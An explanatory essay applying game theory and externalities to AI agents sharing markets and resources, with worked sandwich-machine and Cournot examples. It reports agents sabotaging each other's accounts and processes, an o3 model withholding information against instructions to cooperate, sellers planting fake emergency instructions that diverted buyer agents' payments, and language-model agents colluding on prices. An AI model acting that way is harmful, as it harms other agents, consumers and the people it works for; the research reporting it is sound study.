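# Strategic interdependence among AI agents in a shared, changing environment, and how to evaluate what they do

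## What it means for agents to share an environment

Strategic interdependence means that one party's best choice depends on what others choose. Economists have studied it since the nineteenth century, mostly in firms that sell to the same customers. It now also arises among AI agents, which may trade in the same market, edit the same codebase or draw on the same pool of tasks. What one agent does there changes what the others can gain.

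An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and pursues a goal over many steps. Today it is usually a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with tools attached. The model reads a description of its situation and writes a request, such as to send an email or look up a price. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This cycle sometimes repeats thousands of times. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test built around a simulated vending machine, the agent can read and write emails, search for products, and check its stock and bank balance. It can also fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices through a helper agent.

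Many tests of AI agents involve only one agent. On an exam, the score depends on the questions and the agent, even if a second agent sits the same exam in the next room. A simulated business is less static, because today's purchases limit what the agent can sell tomorrow, but an agent running alone has no competitor whose plans it can upset. It has competitors once other agents open vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished a simulated year with an average of $14,428 when it ran alone and $10,530 when it shared a location with two rival models.

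Agents in a shared environment have a common state, which is everything about the environment that affects what can happen next, such as prices, stocks, cash, rules and remaining tasks. Each agent also has its own payoff, which is its gain or loss by its own measure. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs to distinguish two kinds of system that look alike from outside. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that build one piece of software together have different jobs but no interests of their own. Traders in a market may all have the same instruction, to maximize their own profit, but their interests conflict because each will follow it even where it hurts the others.

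### Two machines on one street

Agent A and agent B each run a sandwich vending machine on the same street. A hundred customers come by every day and want one sandwich each. They split evenly if the prices are equal. If one machine is 20 cents cheaper, seventy customers go to it and thirty to the other. A customer who finds a machine empty walks on and buys nothing.

A sandwich costs the agents $3, and the usual selling price is $4. Every morning each agent sets its price and pays cash for the day's delivery, without knowing what the other has decided. A begins with $210 and B with $150. Sandwiches left over from the day before are out of date, so the agent throws them away in the morning and books their cost as a loss on that day.

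If both agents charge $4 and order fifty sandwiches, each earns $50 a day. Suppose that on day one A orders seventy instead and charges $3.80. It sells them all at a margin of 80 cents and earns $56. B expected an ordinary day and ordered fifty. It sells thirty and earns $30, $20 less than usual.

On day two A goes back to $4, but B still loses $60 by throwing away twenty old sandwiches. B can also afford only forty new ones, because it spent its whole $150 on the first delivery and took in only $120. Ten of its fifty customers therefore find the machine empty, and B misses another $10 of profit.

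| | Nobody cuts | A cuts on day one |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit, day one | $50 | $56 |
| B's profit, day one | $50 | $30 |
| A's profit, day two | $50 | $50 |
| B's profit, day two | $50 | –$20 |

Over the two days, the price cut earned A $6 and cost B $90. B lost $70 of that on a day when both machines charged the same price. Anyone who looked only at day two would probably conclude that B is badly run.

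How much of the harm carries over to the second day depends on details of the state. If the machines sold canned drinks, B's twenty leftovers would still be good on day two. Together with a fresh order of thirty, they would serve all its customers and eliminate the second day's loss. If the machines sold sandwiches but B started with $30 more in the bank, B would still lose the $60 but none of its customers. A's motives also depend on such details. Suppose the ten customers B cannot serve cross the street, and A orders ten extra sandwiches for them. A then earns another $10 on day two, more than it gained from the cut on day one, so A now benefits from B's weakness itself.

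### The street as a stochastic game

A's price thus affected B in two ways. It lowered B's payoff that day, because customers went elsewhere. It also changed the next state, because B started the next day with stale stock and less money, which lowered what B could earn from then on. Economists call such an effect an externality, because it falls on someone else's payoff and is not counted in the acting agent's own.

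Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the model that holds both routes at once. In the notation that Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, use, with small changes, its main parts are these:

- **s** is the state. On the first morning it consists of A's $210, B's $150 and two machines without leftovers.
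- **a** is the joint action, a list of what every agent does at that step. On day one A orders seventy and charges $3.80, while B orders fifty and charges $4.
- **r_i(s, a)** is the payoff to agent i at that step, when the state is s and the agents do a. For A it is $56 and for B $30.
- **P(s' | s, a)** is the transition: the probability that the next state will be s', given that the state was s and the agents did a. On this street nothing is left to chance. With probability 1, the second morning finds A with $266, and B with $120 and twenty stale sandwiches. Bad weather or late deliveries would spread the probability over several possible mornings.

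The agents are interdependent through the joint action a, which appears in both of the last two lines. If each agent's payoff and its stock and cash tomorrow depended only on its own actions, the two could share a street for years without affecting each other.

One more line of algebra puts the routes side by side. Write V_i(s) for the total payoff that agent i can expect from state s to the end, when the agents do a now and keep to fixed ways of choosing afterwards. Then

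V_i(s) = r_i(s, a) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V_i(s')

The sum runs over every possible next state s' and weights what the agent can expect from each by its probability. The factor γ (gamma) is how much a dollar tomorrow is worth relative to a dollar today. Deng and colleagues keep it below 1 because their games never end, but in a two-day game it can be 1. The first term on the right is the route through the current payoff, and the second is the route through the next state. V_i(s') is called the continuation value, and is what the agent can expect over the rest of the game from that state. For B, the two terms add up to 30 – 20 = $10 with A's price cut and 50 + 50 = $100 without it.

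With only one agent, the model is a Markov decision process, the standard description of one decision-maker in a changing world. B also faces a Markov decision process if A follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. B can then forecast A's behavior and plan around it, as it would the weather. B's problem becomes harder when A may change its rule in response to B's.

### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

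A policy is an agent's full rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. "Charge $4 and order fifty" is a policy, and so is "charge what the other machine charged yesterday, and order as many as I sold". Deng and colleagues consider only policies that depend solely on the current state. A language-model agent fits that restriction badly, because it chooses based on whatever text it has in front of it, including old emails and its own notes, and it normally cannot see parts of the state, such as a rival's bank balance. No one has written down its policy either, so the only way to learn it is to watch the agent choose.

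A run is the shared environment played from start to end. On the street, a run lasts two days. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, it lasts a simulated year but ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

The line-up is the set of agents in a run and the position each one holds. Positions matter even on this small street. B's $150 buys only fifty sandwiches, so the price cut that brings A $56 on the first day would bring B only $40, less than leaving the price alone would. If two models swapped machines, they would form a new line-up and could well end with different profits, although neither model had changed.

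A best response is the policy that pays an agent most, given the policies of the others. To find one, give both agents enough cash for seventy sandwiches, let $4 and $3.80 be the only prices, and let each agent order exactly what it will sell. One day's profits are then:

| | B charges $4 | B charges $3.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $4 | A $50, B $50 | A $30, B $56 |
| A charges $3.80 | A $56, B $30 | A $40, B $40 |

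If B charges $4, A earns $56 by charging $3.80 and $50 by charging $4. If B charges $3.80, A earns $40 by charging $3.80 and $30 by charging $4. A therefore does better at $3.80 in both cases, and the same holds for B. When both charge $3.80, each is making its best response to the other, and a set of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. Charging $3.80 and ordering fifty every day is also an equilibrium over a longer run, since neither agent can gain on any day by doing something else. Both would earn more if both charged $4, but then each would have a reason to cut its price. If lower prices were allowed, either agent could raise its earnings from $40 to $42 by cutting from $3.80 to $3.60. Once both charged $3.60, neither would cut to $3.40, because it would then earn $28 instead of $30.

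Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an "announcement test" in which all players announce their strategies at the same moment. The strategies are an equilibrium if nobody then wants to reconsider. Holt and Roth don't claim that the equilibrium always predicts what players do. The table shows a prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation first tried out on real players in January 1950. In that experiment and many later ones, players often managed to cooperate at least to some degree. Holt and Roth take the equilibrium to mean that such cooperation is hard to keep up.

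### From mineral springs to AI agents

The French mathematician Cournot analyzed strategic interdependence in 1838, before it had that name. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, he imagined two owners of identical springs who supply one market. Each chooses the output that earns him the most given the other's output, and they adjust to each other in smaller and smaller steps until neither wants to change. Cournot also saw that both could earn more by agreeing on output, but he thought only "a formal engagement" would hold them to it, because either could gain for a while by breaking the agreement.

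More than a century later, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined the equilibrium for any number of players and any payoffs. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their actions. Shapley then added the state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's proof covered two players with exactly opposed interests, and Deng and colleagues credit Fink with extending it to many players and any payoffs.

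The players in these definitions don't have to be people or firms. An agent qualifies if it has a payoff and a choice of actions. Language-model agents now have both, and they act for long periods in environments where other agents are also acting. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems come up with businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The sums are small so far. One of the businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177.

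Game theory's assumptions do not always hold for AI agents. Nash assumed that players act without communicating, but the agents in Andon Labs' shared vending market are allowed to trade and cooperate. Game theorists can handle this by treating messages as moves. A harder problem is that agents may not find their best responses. Deng and colleagues proved that computing even an approximate equilibrium of a stochastic game, with policies that depend only on the current state, belongs to a class of problems for which they consider fast general methods unlikely. Researchers therefore have to rely largely on experiments to find out what agents will do in a shared environment.

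Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Competition for slots may also have played a part, since an agent that sends one request a minute has little chance when others send thirty a second.

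## How one agent's action reaches another's payoff

In the sandwich example, A's price cut cost B $90 over two days. A figure like that compares two courses of events that differ in one agent's action. To write it down, let a be what all the agents do at some step, and let a* be the same list with only agent i's action changed. The externality of that change on another agent j is then

E_ij = [r_j(s, a*) – r_j(s, a)] + γ Σ [P(s' | s, a*) – P(s' | s, a)] V_j(s')

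The first part is the change in j's payoff at that step, and the sum is the change in j's continuation value. When A cuts its price on day one, B's payoff that day falls by $20 and its continuation value by $70, so the externality is –$20 – $70 = –$90.

The number depends on both what A would otherwise have done and what B is doing. In the one-day price table, A's cut from $4 to $3.80 costs B $20 if B charges $4, but only $16 if B already charges $3.80.

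"Nothing else changes" means that the other agents act as before at the step itself and keep the same policies afterwards. Their later actions may still differ, because those policies can respond to what A did. If B's policy is to charge whatever A charged the day before, B will charge $3.80 on day two, and any profit it loses that way counts as an effect of A's cut. If B instead switches to a new policy, the formula does not cover the resulting change in B's profit.

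### Five routes

An externality can reach j by several routes. It took a given route if the change listed for that route in the middle column would make the effect on j disappear.

| Route | Does the effect on j disappear if... | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | every price stays as it was? | A cuts its price and B loses customers |
| Real value | j's tools, files and stock stay as they were? | One agent deletes a file that another needs |
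| Congestion | there is enough of the shared resource for everyone? | One agent fills the job queue |
| Information | j never learns what i did or said? | One agent passes on a wrong figure |
| A third party's attention | the third party examines every option with equal care? | A buyer stops looking after the first offer |

The routes overlap. Congestion often destroys real value, for instance, because nobody gets back the time lost in a queue.

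Many economists, including Laffont (2018), use the word "externality" only for effects that do not work through the price system. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, traces this restriction to Viner, who in 1931 separated "pecuniary" effects, which work through prices, from "technological" ones. In 1954, Scitovsky described technological effects as direct interactions between producers or consumers that no price covers.

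The street example shows why economists make this distinction. On day one, A gains $6 from its price cut, B loses $20, and seventy customers save 20 cents each, or $14 in all, so the gains and losses sum to zero. A hundred people eat a hundred sandwiches with or without the cut, which changes only who has the money. In the idealized competitive markets of economic theory, gains and losses through prices cancel out in this way.

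The gains and losses no longer cancel on day two, when stale stock and missed sales cost B another $70 that nobody gains. The price cut led to waste because B had to order before it knew A's price and had no credit to cover the lost income. Greenwald and Stiglitz, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, analyze economies with flaws of this kind and conclude that some tax could almost always make somebody better off and nobody worse off. AI agents that cannot see each other's plans will often be in B's position.

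Technological externalities affect others without working through prices. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, gives pollution as a harmful example and research, which adds to general knowledge, as a useful one. Anthropic produced a harmful externality among AI agents when it told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' processes.

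When evaluating agents, it makes sense to count price effects as externalities too, since they reduce B's bank balance just as much as other effects do. The drawback is that "externality" then means no more than interdependence in general, a problem Berta also sees in some economists' definitions. Economists usually treat an externality as a reason to intervene, but under the broad definition it cannot be a reason by itself, because an agent that takes customers from its rival by selling a better sandwich also causes one.

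CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* lists congestion among the external effects of driving, along with air pollution and danger. For a computing example, suppose a system has ten slots and allocates them in proportion to requests. Two agents that send ten requests each get five slots each. If one sends thirty, it can expect 7.5 slots and the other 2.5. If the other then sends thirty as well, both are back at five, but the system has to process sixty requests instead of twenty. The same escalation had gone much further in the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded, where about one request in 20,000 was accepted.

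False or missing information can do harm. Anthropic had an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The more that scout lied, the worse the agent chose. Accuracy fell to 62% with the company's Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with its stronger Mythos 5. In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent affected the whole group when it kept its fact to itself or failed to press it.

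### Whether to answer in kind

How much a rival's move hurts B is separate from whether it gives B a reason to do the same. In the one-day price table, A's price cut hurts B and also strengthens B's reason to cut. B gains $6 by cutting its own price if A charges $4, and $10 if A charges $3.80.

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) calls this case strategic complements. When one firm plays more aggressively, by lowering its price or raising its output, it can change its rivals' marginal profit, the extra profit they would get from playing slightly more aggressively themselves. The strategies are complements if that marginal profit rises and strategic substitutes if it falls.

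Cournot's mineral springs can illustrate substitutes. Suppose the water costs nothing to produce, and the price of a barrel is $12 minus $1 for every barrel the two owners sell in total. If the rival sells four barrels, the other owner earns $15 by selling three and $16 by selling four. If the rival sells six, he earns $9 by selling three and only $8 by selling four. The rival's extra output hurts him, as A's price cut hurt B, but his best response is to sell fewer barrels.

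Bulow and colleagues show that prices can be either complements or substitutes, and so can quantities. Quantities are complements, for example, when a 1% rise in price always reduces demand by the same percentage. They care most about the distinction between complements and substitutes when a firm's action in one market changes its costs in another. For example, a vending agent might expand on one street and thereby get a bulk discount that lowers its costs on a second. If its rivals on the second street respond by selling less, it gains more than the discount, but if they respond by cutting prices, it loses part of the advantage.

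Actions that help others can also be substitutes or complements. If two agents suffer from the same software bug, the one that fixes it helps the other and removes the other's reason to fix it, so the repairs are substitutes. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of complements, in which six scholars decide whether to attend a conference. Scholar 1 values the trip itself at 1, scholar 2 at 2, and so on up to 6. Each pays 4.4 to attend and gains 0.5 from every other scholar who comes. In equilibrium, scholars 3 to 6 attend, and scholar 3's payoff is 3 + 1.5 – 4.4 = 0.1. If scholar 6 stayed at home, scholar 3's payoff from attending would fall to –0.4, and scholar 3 would stay at home too.

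Agents may not react as such calculations predict. Liu and colleagues ran a larger version of the game with fifty agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and had them forecast how many would take part. They forecast too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones.

### Copies that act alike

Agents can also behave alike without affecting each other. In an experiment by Anthropic, thirty agents that ran on the same model and started at the same time were supposed to build a game together. Eighteen of them gave a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

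Agents can choose the same branch name without influencing one another, because their shared model makes their choices correlated. If each agent had worked in its own repository, the shared name would have done no harm. Changing one agent's choice would not have affected the others' results, so every externality would have been zero. In a shared repository, matching names become a problem because agents that send different work to the same branch have to merge it or overwrite one another's work.

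Correlation between the agents' choices determines how often they get in each other's way. Suppose two agents each need a printer and there are two to choose from. They collide half the time if each picks at random, but every time if they are copies that both prefer the printer on the left. A collision lowers their payoffs by the same amount in both cases.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Their payoffs were interdependent from the start, and their similarity helped determine which outcome they reached. Similarity need not be harmful. On the sandwich street, two agents that always choose the same price earn either $50 each or $40 each, and a pair inclined toward $4 does better than a pair that undercut each other. Anthropic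 expects agents outside the laboratory to be less uniform, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on the same company's models.

Common causes also make it hard to recognize interdependence from results alone. If the bakery raises its price, A and B will both earn less on the same day, even if neither affected the other. Distinguishing interdependence from a common cause requires changing one agent's action and checking whether the other's payoff changes, or finding a good substitute for that experiment.

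### The first offer gets the sale

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some language-model agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 and 300. The businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches the listings, writes to businesses, receives offers and pays for one. An order missing even one requirement is worth nothing to the customer. The researchers ran every experiment five times.

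All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. If every customer bought from one of three sellers, the second would get the remaining 27%. If the slowest seller then sped up and answered first, its chance of a sale would rise by 47 points, from 13% to 60%. The seller that had been first would drop to 27% and the one that had been second to 13%, so together they would lose the same 47 points even though their own menus, prices and speed had not changed.

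The effect came from the time of arrival. When Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different orders, the stronger models chose each about equally often, regardless of its position in the list.

If the offers are equally good, a customer who takes the first one hurts only the slower sellers. Customers lose out when a better offer comes too late, and there is some evidence that this happens. In the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when each search returned a hundred businesses instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents were writing to unsuitable businesses and accepting their early, poor offers, but they did not isolate that cause.

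Sellers could also affect their rivals' sales through what they told the buyer. Some descriptions contained invented awards. Others imitated emergency instructions and warned that competitors were under investigation or closed because of a disease outbreak. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the business that used them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

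Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race in which businesses invest in speed instead of quality. They could not observe one because the agents in these markets did not learn from one round to the next, but a simple example shows the incentive. Suppose two sellers face a buyer that always takes the first offer and tosses a coin if both arrive together. Being fast raises a seller's share of sales from a half to one if the rival is slow, and from zero to a half if the rival is fast. The gain is a half either way, so speed is neither a strategic complement nor a substitute here. Both sellers will pay for speed if it costs less than half the value of the sales, even though they will end up with the shares they started with.

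### Free help that agents withhold

The sellers in that market could gain by taking sales from others. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed any such gain in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of one model work for twenty rounds in an imaginary company, and they hold a hundred pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces and brings in $10,000. A public directory shows who has each piece. Agents can ask for pieces and send them free of charge, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell all agents to cooperate and maximize the whole system's revenue.

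If an agent withholds the last piece a colleague needs, its own revenue stays the same, but the colleague has to wait for $10,000. The entire effect is an externality if each agent's payoff is its individual revenue. But the instructions make the group's revenue the goal, and an agent that takes this as its own payoff already counts the colleague's loss, so there is no externality. The experiment therefore tests which of the two payoffs the agents act on.

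A simple program that always asks, sends and submits immediately completed 204 tasks. Eight models from 2025 or earlier did worse, some far worse. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the agents only had to send what others needed and submit their own finished tasks. With automatic replies, they only had to ask and submit. The table gives the results for five models as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks.

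| Model | Nothing automatic | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash helped when asked but was bad at asking for help. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem. It did almost perfectly when software answered its requests, but very badly when its copies had to answer each other. This fits its private reasoning notes, 39% of which mentioned withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. One of o3's notes called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for.

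When senders received a small payment of $1,000 for each piece, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100. The textbook remedy for a helpful externality, which Helbling attributes to Pigou, is a subsidy equal to what others gain. In theory, a much smaller subsidy should be enough here, because sending costs nothing and any bonus makes it worthwhile. Even with the payment, however, o3 completed only half as many tasks as the simple program.

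Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini and GPT-5-mini among the models that fail to cooperate, but the case is weaker for o3-mini. When it wrote its own requests, it answered 95% of the requests it received truthfully and hardly ever mentioned withholding in its notes. When requests were automated, its output fell by two thirds and the number of messages per completed task rose from about 4 to 23. An unwillingness to help would not explain that drop. o3-mini may have lost track among all the messages, in which case the automatic requests themselves caused congestion.

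The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less also has little support. The stronger o3 did worse than o3-mini, but there was no significant correlation between general capability and output across all eight models, and eight are too few to rule one out. Each model also worked only with nine copies of itself, which shared any reluctance it had, so o3's 17% doesn't show how it would have done with agents that answered.

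## Game models of a market with fixed rules

On the sandwich street, harm from one day carried over to the next through stale stock and missing cash. The textbook models of competition have no such carryover. Costs, customers and rules are the same in every round, so a seller's action today can affect its rival's profit tomorrow only by changing what someone decides to do. Researchers can therefore work out exactly how much sellers gain by holding back, and when a threat can stop them from cheating, then compare what AI agents do with those results.

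### Two sellers who choose quantities

In Cournot's model, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers take everything. Suppose the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit that sellers A and B produce together, and each unit costs $10 to make. If A produces q_A and B produces q_B, A's profit is

(100 – q_A – q_B – 10) × q_A = (90 – q_B – q_A) × q_A

A earns nothing if it produces nothing. It also earns nothing if it produces 90 – q_B units, because the price has then fallen to $10. Its profit peaks halfway between, so its best response is

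q_A = (90 – q_B) / 2

If B produces 30 units, A earns the most by also producing 30, and vice versa. The equilibrium is therefore 30 units each, with a price of $40 and a profit of $30 × 30 = $900 for each seller.

If the two acted as one company, they would maximize (90 – Q) × Q by choosing a total Q of 45. Each would produce 22.5 units, the price would be $55, and each would earn $1,012.50. But neither would be making its best response. With B at 22.5, A earns most by producing 33.75, which lowers the price to $43.75, raises A's profit to $1,139, and reduces B's to $759.

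The outcome also affects buyers. Their gain, called consumer surplus, is the difference between the most they were willing to pay and what they paid. At the equilibrium, the buyer willing to pay the most saves almost $60 and the last buyer saves nothing. The average saving is therefore $30 per unit, or $1,800 across 60 units.

| | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A and B | Consumer surplus |
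|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 30 and 30 | $40 | $900 and $900 | $1,800 |
| Highest joint profit | 22.5 and 22.5 | $55 | $1,012.50 each | $1,012.50 |
| A deviates from it | 33.75 and 22.5 | $43.75 | $1,139 and $759 | $1,582 |

When the sellers each cut their output from 30 to 22.5 units, they gain $225 between them and buyers lose $787.50. The $562.50 difference is the net value lost because fifteen units are no longer made, each of which would have cost $10 to make and been worth $40 to $55 to a buyer.

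A's deviation costs B $253 but brings buyers about $570. An evaluation that counted only the agents' effects on one another would therefore wrongly rate A higher for holding back than for deviating.

### When a threat is enough

If the game is played once, each seller has every reason to exceed 22.5. Repetition lets B respond. Suppose both sellers follow this policy: produce 22.5 as long as nobody has produced more, and 30 forever after somebody has. A dollar in every round from now on is worth 1/(1 – γ) today, where γ is again the value of a dollar in the next round relative to one now. Sticking to the policy is worth

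1,012.50 / (1 – γ)

and deviating is worth

1,139.06 + 900γ / (1 – γ)

The first is at least as large as the second if

γ ≥ (1,139.06 – 1,012.50) / (1,139.06 – 900) = 9/17, or about 0.53

A gains $126.56 once and loses $112.50 in every later round. The threat is believable because 30 each is an equilibrium. If each expects the other to produce 30, neither can do better by producing a different amount, so neither hurts itself by carrying out the punishment.

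Less patient sellers can still hold back a little. If they aim for 25 units each, they earn $1,000 apiece, and the same calculation gives a threshold of only 0.36. Many other outcomes are also possible, including the plain equilibrium in every round. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory of repeated games describes what players can sustain but does not predict what they will do.

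The argument also depends on B noticing the deviation. In this market, B can work out A's output from the price and its own output. If B took two rounds to react instead of one, A would gain for two rounds before the punishment began, and the threshold would rise to 0.73. If demand also fluctuated, B could not tell whether the price had dropped because A had raised its output or because demand had fallen.

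The patience requirement is fairly weak. An agent that decides daily meets it by valuing tomorrow's dollar at 53 cents or more. But an agent instructed to maximize profit in the current round has a γ of zero, so no threat of future punishment can restrain it.

Finally, there must be no known last round. If both sellers know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a deviation in it, so both produce 30. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they produce 30 in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end avoids this. If sellers don't otherwise discount the future, they can each keep producing 22.5 as long as the probability of another round is always at least 9/17.

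### Sellers who choose prices

In the Bertrand model, sellers set prices and all buyers go to the cheapest. With the same demand and costs, two sellers that both charge $40 still earn $900 each. But if one charges $39.99, it sells to everyone and earns almost $1,800. The other then has the same reason to undercut, and this continues until the price reaches the cost of $10. The sellers then earn nothing, and consumer surplus is $4,050, more than twice as much as in the Cournot equilibrium.

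Although sellers compete more fiercely when they set prices than when they choose quantities, they find it slightly easier to collude in the repeated game. If both charge $55, a seller that undercuts by a cent almost doubles its profit, from $1,012.50 to about $2,025, but afterwards it earns nothing instead of the $900 it would earn in the quantity game. The harsher punishment outweighs the stronger temptation, so the threshold for collusion is 1/2 instead of 9/17. The threshold rises to 2/3 with three sellers and 7/8 with eight, because each has a smaller share to protect.

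The street with the two sandwich machines lies in between, because the cheaper machine attracted some, but not all, of the other's customers. Economists call such products differentiated. Their equilibrium price is above cost, so to tell whether sellers are holding back from competing, researchers have to compare the actual price with the equilibrium price, not with cost.

Software that learned to set prices by trial and error existed long before language models. Bichler and colleagues had seven standard learning algorithms compete in pairs for ten million rounds in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. The price ended up close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings, although some took millions of rounds. Language models bring general knowledge about business and can settle into a pattern within a few dozen rounds.

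### Language models in quantity games

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, each run one of two identical firms. In each round, each copy chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its firm's costs. Each copy saw its own past results, total output and the price, but not the formulas behind them. Across nine runs of 300 rounds each, output over the last fifty rounds fell as low as half the equilibrium level. Average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the equilibrium price.

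These percentages depend on buyers spending the same total whatever the price, which is unusual for a market. The sellers can always earn more together by producing less, so there is no monopoly price. In the units of the experiment, each firm earns 60 at the equilibrium and would earn 97.5 if both halved their output.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that GPT-4 held back on purpose rather than failing to find the best output. Their evidence is partly that the agents chose nearly the best investment throughout, but investment was the easier decision, since the best choice was always the maximum stated in the prompt. A better argument is that GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always produced the equilibrium amount, and in all three against a program that made its best response to the previous round.

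Even this does not settle the matter, because the other agent is also learning, so its behavior keeps changing. If two agents happen to cut output at about the same time, both see their profits rise, and both may learn to produce less even if threats play no role. One can test whether threats are involved by forcing one seller to deviate and observing how the other responds.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports such a test with Google's Gemini Pro. One of its Cournot games is the example above at one sixth of the scale, so its quantities are multiplied by six here. Both agents began at the equilibrium of 30. One cut its output to 24 in the second round and to 22.5 in the third, the other followed, and by round five both were producing 22.5. The researchers then made one seller produce 33.75, the most profitable deviation, and the other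 agent raised its output to 30. When the researchers cut the first seller's output to 15, the other agent returned to 22.5.

The increase to 30 is weak evidence, because a seller that cared only about that round would have produced about 28. The return to 22.5 is stronger evidence, because the agent gave up immediate profit to restore the arrangement. Its most profitable response to the rival's 15 units would have been 37.5.

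The agents also behaved differently as the end approached. In a ten-round game, one agent raised its output to 27 in round nine, and in the last round an agent produced 31.5, the best response to 27. The agents had cooperated until late in the game, although in theory cooperation should never start when the end is known.

In games with more than two agents, Gemini cooperated when it could see what each of the others did. It behaved erratically when it saw only the total, even though the total determines the price and would reveal any deviation. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents care about fairness between individuals, which the agents also mention in their written reasoning. But the agents may equally have found the total harder to interpret.

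In another experiment by the same researchers, agents bid for a fixed resource that was divided in proportion to the bids, like the ten slots in the earlier congestion example. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. The agents learned to bid low, but the prompt had explained the advantage of doing so and told them to signal with low bids, match each other's low bids and punish high ones. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out such a plan, but gives little evidence of whether it would have devised one unprompted. The low bids also reduce what the resource's owner would receive, from 1 to 0.2.

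### Price games, with and without talk

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was among the first studies to test language models as price-setters. Two copies of GPT-4 sold differentiated products for 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices and wrote notes for their own later use, but they could not communicate. Prices rose above the equilibrium under both prompts the researchers compared. Under one prompt, joint profits came close to those of a monopoly, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly level. A later test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave similar results.

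In Anthropic's version, three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

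Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they bind nobody and sending them doesn't change anyone's payoffs. A seller that has promised in a chat channel to charge $55 gains as much by charging $54.99 as it would have without the promise. Talk can still help sellers settle on one of the many outcomes that repeated play makes possible. Without talk, each seller has to guess which price the others have in mind.

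*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured the effect of such messages in simpler games. Pairs of small models with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) played four games with two possible actions, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted ten rounds, and in half of the 19,200 pairings the players exchanged one sentence before every round. The share of rounds in which a player changed its action fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them. Both players cooperated 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and earned more.

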